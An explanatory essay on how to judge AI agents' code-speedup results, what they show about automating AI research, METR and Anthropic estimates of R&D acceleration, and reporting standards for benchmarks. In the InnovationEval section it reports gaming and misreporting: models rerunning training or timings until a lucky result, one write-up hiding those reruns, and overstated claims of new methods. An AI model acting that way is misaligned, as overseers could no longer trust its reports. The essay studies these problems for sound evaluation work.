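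When many devices train one model, they also have to exchange results. Suppose each device calculates for 100 milliseconds per step and exchanges data for 80 milliseconds at the same time. The step takes 100 milliseconds, because it ends when the slower activity finishes. An optimization that halves the calculation time would give a 2× speedup on a single device, but here the exchange still takes 80 milliseconds, so the speedup is only 1.25×. If the exchange takes 100 milliseconds or more, the optimization saves no time.

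Memory can impose a similar limit. Some of the optimizer step, which updates the model's parameters, consists almost entirely of moving data. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this step has to move about 88 billion bytes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this would take 59 milliseconds and measured 56, so faster arithmetic would make no difference.

Meta's kernels show that a larger batch can raise or lower the speedup. The fused kernel for one part of a ranking model was 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on small batches, but only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on large ones. For a kernel that converts ID numbers, the speedup on an older MTIA chip rose from 0.78× on a batch of 2,000 to 4.07× on a batch of 50,000. On the newer chip, it was 0.80× for the larger batch. Meta switches back to PyTorch wherever the generated kernel is slower.

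Anthropic's training task involves a small language model on a CPU, so it doesn't test communication between GPUs or the memory limits of large training runs. A 69.61× speedup on it could come largely from reducing overhead that hardly matters in Anthropic's own training. A change to the learning method that helps a small model learn in fewer steps may not help a large one.

### Which measurement would settle the claim

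The right end-to-end test depends on what someone claims to have improved:

| Claim | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A kernel speeds up a model's training steps | Time per step in the full training program, with the old and new kernel, on the intended number of devices |
| A change shortens training | Total time until the full-size model reaches the same quality |
| A kernel lets a service handle more users | Requests per second on the same hardware and real traffic, with the same limits on delay and output quality |
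| A change saves a company computing resources | Resources used across all machines for the same work, before and after deployment |
| A trick works at larger scale | The same comparison at several model sizes and device counts, including the scale in the claim |

If a full-scale training run is too expensive, timing a few hundred steps at full scale can settle the claim about step time, but not the claim about total training time if the change affects how the model learns. A profile of the original program makes either test more informative, because it gives the share f and therefore a predicted speedup for the whole program. If a kernel took 5% of the time and the whole program becomes 1.3 times as fast, the kernel can't be the only cause. The new version may have changed another setting, or the two timings may not cover the same work.

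## What a speedup shows about automating AI research

Suppose an agent's 50× speedup is sound: the baseline was strong, the output is correct, the timing was fair and the result is typical of the agent. Anyone who concludes from this that AI is accelerating AI progress still has to make four inferences, and each can fail:

| Inference | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| From a high speedup to skill at optimization | The model may have practiced on very similar tasks |
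| From skill at optimization to skill at research | Research also involves choosing the problem, the measure of success and which results to trust |
| From skill at research to faster research | People may spend the time they save on checking the agent's work |
| From faster research to faster AI progress | Progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers' time |

If the measurement was careful, the first inference is fairly safe. The main remaining doubt is whether the model has trained on similar tasks, a concern METR raised about Claude Mythos 5.1 and the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun in findings that Anthropic published in September 2026. If it has, it will probably do worse on unfamiliar programs than its score suggests. But it is still good at speeding up training code, which AI companies very much want to do. The other three inferences are more doubtful.

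### What a rule-out evaluation can tell

A rule-out evaluation avoids most of this chain by using a low score to show what a model can't do. A model that can't reach 4× on the training task can't do a junior researcher's job, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model can.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being able to do the whole job, and any model that can do it will pass the test. If 20% of the models that can't do the job also pass, a pass raises the chance to 36% and a failure lowers it to zero. If 90% of them pass, a pass raises the chance only to 11%, and hardly any model fails. The test is then almost useless for judging whether a model can do the whole job, even if scores keep rising.

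Anthropic made its scores easier to interpret by estimating how long an expert would need to reach them. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, gives these equivalents:

| Task | Score | Equivalent expert time | Mythos Preview's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 4× | 1 hour | 399.42× |
| | 200× | 8 hours | |
| | 300× | 40 hours | |
| Speeding up training code | above 4× | 4–8 hours | 51.91× |
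| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | above 12 | 4 hours | 30.87 |
| Forecasting a time series | error below 5.3 | 40 hours | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler | 90% of complex tests | 40 hours | 77.2% |

The amount of labor a speedup ratio represents depends on the starting point and the task. On the kernel task, going from 4× to 200× makes the program 50 times faster and takes an expert 7 more hours. Going from 200× to 300× makes it only 1.5 times faster but takes another 32 hours. If the original program ran for 10 minutes, the first step would save 147 seconds and the second would save one second. A 4× speedup counts as 1 hour of work on the kernel task and 4 to 8 hours on the training task.

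Expert hours are more meaningful than multiples, but they have limits too. The kernel scale ends at 300×, so we can't use it to tell whether Mythos Preview's 399.42× would take an expert 50 hours or 500. The hours also measure only how hard one result is for a person, so they don't show which other 40-hour jobs the model could do. An expert working on a kernel for a week probably spends much of that time writing, timing and discarding versions, which an agent can do quickly, but a week spent finding out why a large training run failed may involve little work of that kind.

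### How Anthropic's tasks lost their purpose

Claude Opus 4 fell short of the 4× mark on the training task, but later models far exceeded it. In the April 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that the tasks no longer gave any evidence that its models were short of the threshold. It published the scores to compare models, but did not use them in its decision. By September it had stopped running the tasks for Mythos 5.1.

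The threshold had also changed. Under Anthropic's current policy, it is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. A score equivalent to 40 hours of work is little evidence of either.

Anthropic now relies mainly on its experience using the models. In April its responsible scaling officer judged, from talking to employees and observing their work, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. A survey of 18 staff members supported this judgment. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. This evidence is more relevant than a speedup but much harder for outsiders to check, as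 Anthropic acknowledges.

Another replacement is CoBench, an internal test built from problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they were at the time and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short of that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have stopped investigating sooner. Scores on a more realistic test can therefore still depend on how long a model keeps investigating.

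Other testers have also reached the limits of their tests. In 2024, few tests of AI research ability existed, and no highly realistic one allowed a direct comparison with people, so Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR built *RE-Bench*, seven research tasks that people and agents attempted under the same conditions. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

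### Why optimization may matter a great deal

A test that can no longer rule out an ability can still measure something important. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that research rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. An agent that can improve a program towards a fixed goal can do a large part of that work.

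On this view, AI could greatly accelerate research without learning to choose good problems. Researchers would spend nearly all their time setting directions, and each could direct many more projects than before. Anthropic expects that learning to choose well may only be a matter of time, because models have acquired other abilities that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining jokes.

Its best example goes beyond speedups. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success had a clear measure, which was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.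 They proposed and ran the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

An outside test of Mythos Preview had similar results. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also noted that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it was clearly defined and gave fast feedback.

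Anthropic also tried to measure judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked models to suggest one. Another model, which was given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. But at 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that their judgment is better than researchers'.

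### Results on work that needs judgment

Optimization is only part of research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty research tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. A speedup is probably direct evidence about only a few of them.

METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 show how uneven a model's abilities can be across AI research tasks. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did very well on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun but was below expert level on the two tests that required more judgment, an open-ended research project with a written report and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model was strongest where feedback is plentiful and success has a clear numerical measure,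 and suspected that strength on such tasks alone would not fully automate or drastically accelerate AI research.

In the June assessment, METR reported that Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. A speedup task can't reveal this weakness, because whoever sets the task has already chosen the measure.

The pattern continued with Claude Mythos 5.2. In November, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of its result on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic had a chance to edit this summary before METR approved the final text.

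Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a useful training method. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They gave two models the research problem addressed by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

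Prime Intellect had tested the same two models on its version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which also measures an agent's result as a share of a human improvement:

| Model | Share of the human record's improvement (Prime Intellect) | Share of SDPO's improvement (Owen and Bye) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.7% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 15% |

Fable 5 was far ahead on the speedrun and behind on InnovationEval. A lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the difference. In the speedrun, Prime Intellect gave each run eight GPUs, so Fable 5 used at most about 1,700 GPU-hours in its 8.7 days, little more than half of its InnovationEval allowance. The results more likely differ because the speedrun rewards many small adjustments to a known program, while InnovationEval requires a new idea that works. The exact percentages matter less than this contrast, because both comparisons rest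 on few runs and InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention.

Owen and Bye also found that newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still didn't match its result. Neither did Fable 5 when it received the text of the paper. These models are very good at making working code faster, but they evidently had difficulty turning even a known idea into a working method.

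Another approach is to give agents the central question of an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports such tests on two papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. A companion post, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that benchmarks have encouraged too much optimism because they cover only narrow tasks with easily verified answers. However, two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favor their own approach when grading.

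There is also good evidence that the gap in judgment is not permanent. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Each model chose its experiments, and the same separate coding agent ran them for every model, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the score. Across eight research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The 95% interval for the reduction in computing power runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the lead could be small. The problems were also fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure how well models choose what to study.

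TasteVal's trend depends heavily on the measure used. The models' advantage in computing power saved has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores show no acceleration. The two measures can diverge because of diminishing returns. Suppose a researcher's score rises by 1 point whenever computing power doubles. An agent that leads by 1 point can then match the researcher with half the computing power, a multiplier of 2×. If the score rises by only half a point per doubling, the same lead gives a multiplier of 4×. The multiplier can thus rise quickly while the quality of the results improves slowly, as can also happen with a speedup close to the hardware limit.

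### Does a capable agent save researchers time?

Timing people who work with an agent measures its usefulness more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to make the program as fast as the others did in eight, so the newer model cut the time needed by a factor of about 1.8 (8 ÷ 4.4).

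On Anthropic's training task, the programs written by Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards) were 2.3 times as fast as those by Opus 4.6. This factor compares the finished programs. The factor of 1.8 comes from a different task and compares the human effort behind equally good programs. Only the factor of 1.8 is relevant to how fast researchers work, but it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also comes from an optimization task, the kind of task models are best at.

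Checking can use up much of the time an agent saves. Suppose a job takes a researcher 10 hours. If an agent does it instead, but the researcher needs 1 hour to describe the job and 4 hours to check the result, the researcher works twice as fast, however quick the agent is. In one session at Anthropic, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial that Mythos Preview had written, and still found errors after asking it to check the facts. Anthropic also reports that code review has become a bottleneck now that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It believes this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

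InnovationEval shows why models' research reports need checking. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Mythos Preview had similarly repeated timing measurements until it got a lucky result. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns, and both its write-up and Fable 5's claimed new methods that were largely old or had little effect. A company that accepted such reports without review would end up pursuing many false leads.

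Even a model's successful contributions can look larger than they are. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had produced a major research result on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was unclear from the full history who deserved the credit.

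Some shrinkage was predictable, because the most impressive early reports are likely to include the most exaggerated ones, just as the fastest of many timings is likely to be a lucky one. Anthropic also looked only at positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. METR warns that published accounts of AI's contributions are biased towards successes and hard to compare with human effort.

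### From productivity to progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4×. Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even a true 4× productivity gain would not quadruple the pace of AI progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and each further gain tends to take more effort than the last. Anthropic estimated that the overall multiplier on progress was below 2×, and that doubling the pace through productivity alone would take a gain of about 40×, roughly ten times the one reported.

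Two simple models illustrate what this estimate implies. Under Amdahl's law, if a 40× productivity gain doubles the pace of progress, researchers' work must make up 51% of the total. A 4× gain then speeds up progress by 1.6×. In the second model, every doubling of productivity raises the pace by the same percentage, so a 4× gain speeds up progress by only 1.3×. If the true productivity gain was 2×, the speedups would be 1.3× under the first model and 1.1× under the second. Anthropic published only the limit of 2×.

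A speedup is less direct evidence of the rate of AI progress than the survey, because it covers one kind of task, whereas the survey asked about all of a researcher's work. Converting a 50× training speedup into a rate of AI progress requires knowing how much of that work the speedup affects.

### Measuring acceleration directly

One can also measure directly whether new models are improving faster than before. Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into a single index of ability, based on one from Epoch AI, and compares its recent rise with the earlier trend. If the index isn't rising faster, AI is probably not accelerating progress much. If it is rising faster, researchers still have to find out why.

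In April 2026, Anthropic found that the index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the start date chosen for the recent period. It did not attribute this to AI. The researchers responsible for the advances told Anthropic that the models of the time had given them little help. In addition, a rise that ends with Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models.

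METR then examined the question from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. The estimates compare the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025:

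| Measure | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2×, plausibly 1.3× to 3× |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of human advances before Mythos Preview.

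The 80% matters because Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1, which is above it. METR's range therefore includes some paces that would meet the threshold and some that wouldn't.

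Anthropic's own estimates were also close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

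The two organizations also interpret the trend differently. In September, Anthropic interpreted its index as showing a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. A jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart over a single year. Suppose the index used to rise by 12 points a year. An extra jump of 11 points would make the first year's rise 23 points, and so would a pace 1.9 times as fast. The two cases would differ clearly only in the second year, when the index would rise by 12 points after a one-time jump and by 23 under a lasting acceleration. The latest scores are too imprecise to show which happened. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in June and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 in September, but the 95% interval for the second score alone runs from 158.2 to 169.0.

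The difference matters for forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, possibly less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, which is a reason to take the extrapolation seriously. But it has no basis if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump.

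Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index also shares a weakness with speedups, since much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If developers increasingly train models on such tasks, the index could accelerate more than research does.

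## What a speedup report should contain

A full account of how a published speedup was obtained makes it easy to spot many errors that readers can't detect from the number alone. High-performance computing has long had standards for such accounts, which cover much of what a report on an AI agent needs.

### Bailey's guidelines

After mocking his field's habits in 1991, Bailey proposed nine serious guidelines. He wants authors to follow a benchmark's own rules, to compare programs that have had similar tuning, and to prefer elapsed time to derived figures such as calculations per second. Authors who count calculations should use the count from an efficient serial program, so that a wasteful method's extra work doesn't inflate its rate. For a parallel speedup, the single-processor baseline should be a well-tuned program without code for exchanging messages between processors. That code can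 easily make the baseline take 20% longer, which would turn a true speedup of 10× into 12×. Authors should also disclose whether they made the problem larger as they added processors.

Another guideline permits only measured results, not projections. In one paper that Bailey kept, 17 of the 33 figures for competing machines were projections or estimates. A projection can be far from the measured result. Götschel, Minion and colleagues (2020), in *Twelve Ways To Fool The Masses When Giving Parallel-In-Time Results*, calculated a speedup of 7.1× by counting the iterations that a serial and a parallel program needed. On a real computer, the serial program took 44.3 seconds and the parallel program took 18.3 seconds, a speedup of 2.4×.

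The remaining guidelines concern disclosure. Authors should describe the hardware, software, algorithms, number formats, tuning and timing in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should also put important qualifications in the abstract, because many people read nothing else. One abstract in Bailey's collection compared a program's speed with that of a Cray-2, although the author had apparently never run the program on one. Thirteen pages later, the author gave a timing on a smaller computer, described as about a quarter as fast as a Cray-2 processor. An AI company's equivalent of the abstract is the headline or chart in its announcement.

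### Hoefler and Belli's survey and rules

Many papers still left out basic information more than two decades after Bailey's satire. *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) examined 120 papers from three leading conferences and found results it could assess in 95 of them. Of these 95, 79 named the processor, but only 35 described the compiler and its settings, and only 7 made their code available. Of the 39 papers that reported speedups, 15 didn't give the baseline's absolute performance. Only 4 of the 51 papers that averaged their results specified which kind of average they used.

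Hoefler and Belli proposed twelve rules, which in brief are:

1. State whether a parallel speedup's baseline is the parallel program on one processor or the best serial program, and give its absolute performance.
2. Give the reason for using only part of a benchmark or part of a machine.
3. Use the arithmetic mean for costs, such as times, and the harmonic mean for rates.
4. Average the underlying costs or rates instead of their ratios wherever possible.
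5. State whether the measurements vary between runs, and give confidence intervals if they do.
6. Don't assume that measurements follow a bell curve without checking.
7. Compare varying measurements with a sound statistical method.
8. Consider whether a mean or median is useful at all, since some users care about the slowest cases.
9. Document the whole setup and every factor that varied.
10. For parallel programs, describe how the timing, synchronization and summarizing worked.
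11. Show an upper bound on performance if possible.
12. Plot enough information to interpret the results, and join points with lines only where the values in between are meaningful.

The baseline's absolute performance is especially useful because readers need it, along with the speedup ratio, to work out the new program's running time and compare that with the hardware limit. *Benchmarking data science* (Hoefler, 2022) later presented a similar list of twelve fallacies, with a recommendation for each.

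### What the older rules did not foresee

Both sets of rules assume that a person wrote the program and knows how it works. An AI agent may find a flaw in the harness and exploit it without anyone noticing, so a report also has to describe the defenses against this and what they caught.

The result also depends on the model and its scaffold, as Claude Opus 4.6's kernel scores showed, so a full description of the setup includes the model version, the prompts, the tools and the limits on each attempt.

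The older rules treat the effort of writing a program as tuning, which authors describe but rarely measure. An agent's effort can be measured in money, because each attempt uses tokens, the word fragments that companies bill for when someone uses a language model. Unlike a supercomputer, a model could also have seen the benchmark before. Budanaz and colleagues note that developers train agents on GPU-kernel tasks with reinforcement learning, so a high score may partly reflect that training.

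General standards for testing AI fill only some of these gaps. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft standard until March 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of agents. It says that agents raise additional issues, including their reliability, scaffolds and the setup of the test environment.

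### HPCAgent-Bench

HPCAgent-Bench, which Budanaz, Torsten Hoefler and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most direct link between the older rules and the testing of agents. It contains 722 kernels: 262 short loops, 179 pieces of scientific software such as weather and plasma models, and 281 machine learning operations and networks. A harness outside the agent's environment checks and times every program, so agents can't report their own times.

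Budanaz and colleagues recommend single-submission runs, in which an agent can request any number of practice scores but submit only one final answer. This prevents it from resubmitting until it gets a lucky grade. In their tests, the limit made no practical difference to speed, as agents with a single submission wrote programs 0.97 to 0.98 times as fast as those with unlimited submissions.

The benchmark's main contribution is its method for comparing two versions of an agent's setup. The versions differ in only one part, such as a tool or a set of instructions, and both attempt the same kernels under the same limits. The judge then compares their success rates, their speedups on the kernels that both solved, and their token costs on all the kernels. Budanaz and colleagues illustrate this with invented speedups on eight kernels:

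| Kernel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2× | 4× | failed | 1× | 8× | 2× | 4× | 1× |
| After the change | 4× | 4× | 2× | 0.5× | 16× | 2× | 8× | 1× |

On the seven kernels that both versions solved, the geometric mean rises from 2.44× to 2.97×, a ratio of 1.22. The protocol tests whether this could be chance by using the differences on each kernel. Three speedups doubled, one halved and three stayed the same. If the change had no effect, each of the four differences could equally well have gone the other way, giving 16 possible patterns. In 10 of them, the overall effect is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The p-value is therefore 10 ÷ 16, or 0.63, so the apparent 22% improvement could easily be due to chance.

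A result like this doesn't show that the change is useless either, because seven kernels are too few to tell. The protocol therefore adds an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a factor of 1.2 in speed or cost, or 10 percentage points in success rate. It then labels each comparison different, equivalent or inconclusive. A correction for the number of comparisons limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

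They made 48 comparisons, with these verdicts:

| Measure | Different | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 | 5 | 37 |
| Token cost | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Success rate | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Three of the six significant changes in speed were slowdowns. The results for a package of profiling tools and advice show why a report needs both the correction and the full list of comparisons. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the package appeared to make Fortran programs 1.57 times as fast (95% interval 1.09 to 2.28), and someone who published only this result could have advertised a 57% improvement. After the correction, the result was inconclusive. The same package made the model's GPU programs significantly slower, at 0.64 times the usual speed. Over all seven comparisons, the ratio was 0.96, which was also inconclusive.

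Many verdicts were inconclusive because each comparison used at most 40 of the benchmark's 722 kernels and each setup attempted every kernel only once, so a typical comparison could detect only large effects. Budanaz and colleagues tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, and no proprietary ones. Two of their experiments also allowed unlimited submissions, contrary to their own recommendation. They average speedups with the geometric mean, although Hoefler and Belli, in their fourth rule, prefer averaging the running times. The method is therefore more valuable at present than the findings about particular tools.

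It is also stricter than common practice. Budanaz and colleagues reviewed 19 other code-optimization benchmarks and found that ten reported what the model cost to run, five kept the test inputs hidden from the agent, and four gave an interval or spread for their results. None used statistical tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Their own benchmark, HPCAgent-Bench, meets all of these criteria, but they also chose the criteria.

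### Counting tokens

Token costs are surprisingly hard to compare. At each step, an agent usually sends the model the entire conversation so far, most of which the model has already processed. Providers keep this repeated part in a cache and typically charge a tenth of the normal input price for it. A report can therefore count cached tokens at a tenth, ignore them or count them in full. Suppose two agents solve the same tasks:

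| Millions of tokens | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cached input | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total with cached input at a tenth | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total without cached input | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total with cached input in full | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Agent A is cheaper if the report ignores cached input and more expensive if the report counts it. Similarly, in HPCAgent-Bench, running Qwen3.8-27B in the OpenHands scaffold instead of Claude Code cost about the same when cached input was ignored, but 2.34 times less when it was counted in full.

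By default, Budanaz and colleagues weight new input and output tokens equally and count each cached input token as a tenth of a token. Other researchers count an output token as six input tokens. A report should therefore give separate counts for cached input, new input and output tokens, as Budanaz and colleagues do, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### A minimum report

A speedup report should also give the build and runtime settings as well as the processor. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a collection of 32 optimization tasks for whole applications, found that identical source code had speedups from 0.29× to 2.12× depending on these settings. The benchmark stores each score with the program, the execution settings, and the versions of the task and the checking software.

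Agarwal and colleagues compare each kernel with the fastest of three baselines and state which tasks they excluded and why. They also recheck every claimed speedup in a separate process. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) treats a speedup as a claim that needs correctness checks and expert verification, although only one expert reviewed its suspicious cases.

A single score can hide important differences. Zhang and colleagues report correctness, speed and memory use separately. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash solved 99% of the tasks with chains of operations, but its kernels' average speedup was only 0.65×. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* compared the official rankings of eight agents on GSO and SWE-fficiency, which disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs of agents. In SWE-fficiency, the ten tasks with the worst speedups accounted for 58.5% to 82.8%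 of the weight in an agent's score. If a report includes the results for each task, readers can check whether a ranking depends on only a few of them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common methods of analyzing benchmarks may also fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

The table below lists the minimum a speedup report should contain, combining these practices with some new items. The last column gives each item's source or marks it as proposed here.

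| Item | What to state | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The result and the conclusion the authors draw from it | A faster kernel and faster research are different claims | Proposed here |
| Baseline | Its version, settings, running time and tuning | A weak baseline inflates the speedup | Bailey; Hoefler and Belli |
| Hardware and precision | Processor, number formats, software versions and build settings | The same code can be faster on one setup and slower on another | Bailey; *Accelerate Bench* |
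| Correctness | Test inputs, tolerances, human review, and excluded tasks with reasons | Wrong programs can be very fast | Agarwal and colleagues; *PERFOPT-Bench* |
| Timing | What the clock covers, warm-up, synchronization, and the number and spread of runs | Timing errors can look like large speedups | Hoefler and Belli |
| Attempts | All attempts, models and scaffolds tried, and the rule for choosing the published result | The best of many results is better than a typical one | Choice of best kernel: Zhang and colleagues; full count: proposed here |
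| Tasks | The speedup on every task, including slowdowns, and all failures | An average can rise because an agent fails hard tasks | Success rate beside speed: Budanaz and colleagues; full list: proposed here |
| Summary | The type of average and a confidence interval | Different averages answer different questions | Hoefler and Belli |
| Workload | The component's share of the total running time, and the measured speedup of the whole | A large speedup of a small part saves little time | Proposed here |
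| Cost | New, cached and output tokens, price, computing time and hours of human help | A small speedup may cost more than it saves | Tokens: Budanaz and colleagues; the rest: proposed here |
| Training | Whether the model may have seen the tasks or their solutions, or practiced on similar tasks | Familiar tasks overstate how well it does on new ones | Proposed here |
| Access | A link to the code and data, or an auditor's name and what the auditor could see | Outsiders need a way to find errors | Release: Budanaz and colleagues; audit: proposed here |

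Authors who can't provide an item should mark it as missing and give the reason, so that readers can take the gap into account instead of assuming that someone checked. For example, a developer that uses another company's model often can't know what was in its training data.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a company announces: "Our agent speeds up AI code 34x." With invented details, a version that follows the table could read:

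> Our agent wrote replacements for 40 GPU kernels from an open-weight language model. We conclude that it is useful for this kind of optimization, but we have not measured its effect on the pace of our research. Each kernel's baseline was the fastest of eager PyTorch, compiled PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries. We ran everything on one H100 GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, and the linked files give all versions, settings and tolerances. The agent made 12 attempts per kernel with one model and one scaffold. We kept the fastest program that passed our tests on hidden inputs of several sizes, and read its code. We then timed it and the baseline 30 times each on new inputs, after a warm-up run and with full synchronization. We excluded no tasks, and the agent solved 34 of the 40. On the solved tasks, the geometric mean speedup was 1.38× (95% interval 1.17× to 1.63×), and 11 of the 34 programs were no faster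 than the baseline. The 40 kernels take up 18% of the language model's running time. With the faster replacements installed, we measured a speedup of 1.04× for the whole model. The project used 60 million new input tokens, 900 million cached tokens and 36 million output tokens, which together cost $1,650. It also took 310 GPU-hours and 25 hours of our engineers' time. Optimized versions of nine kernels were public before the agent's model finished training. Without those nine, the geometric mean speedup was 1.31×. All programs and timings are public, including those of failed attempts, and an outside laboratory repeated ten measurements of its choice.

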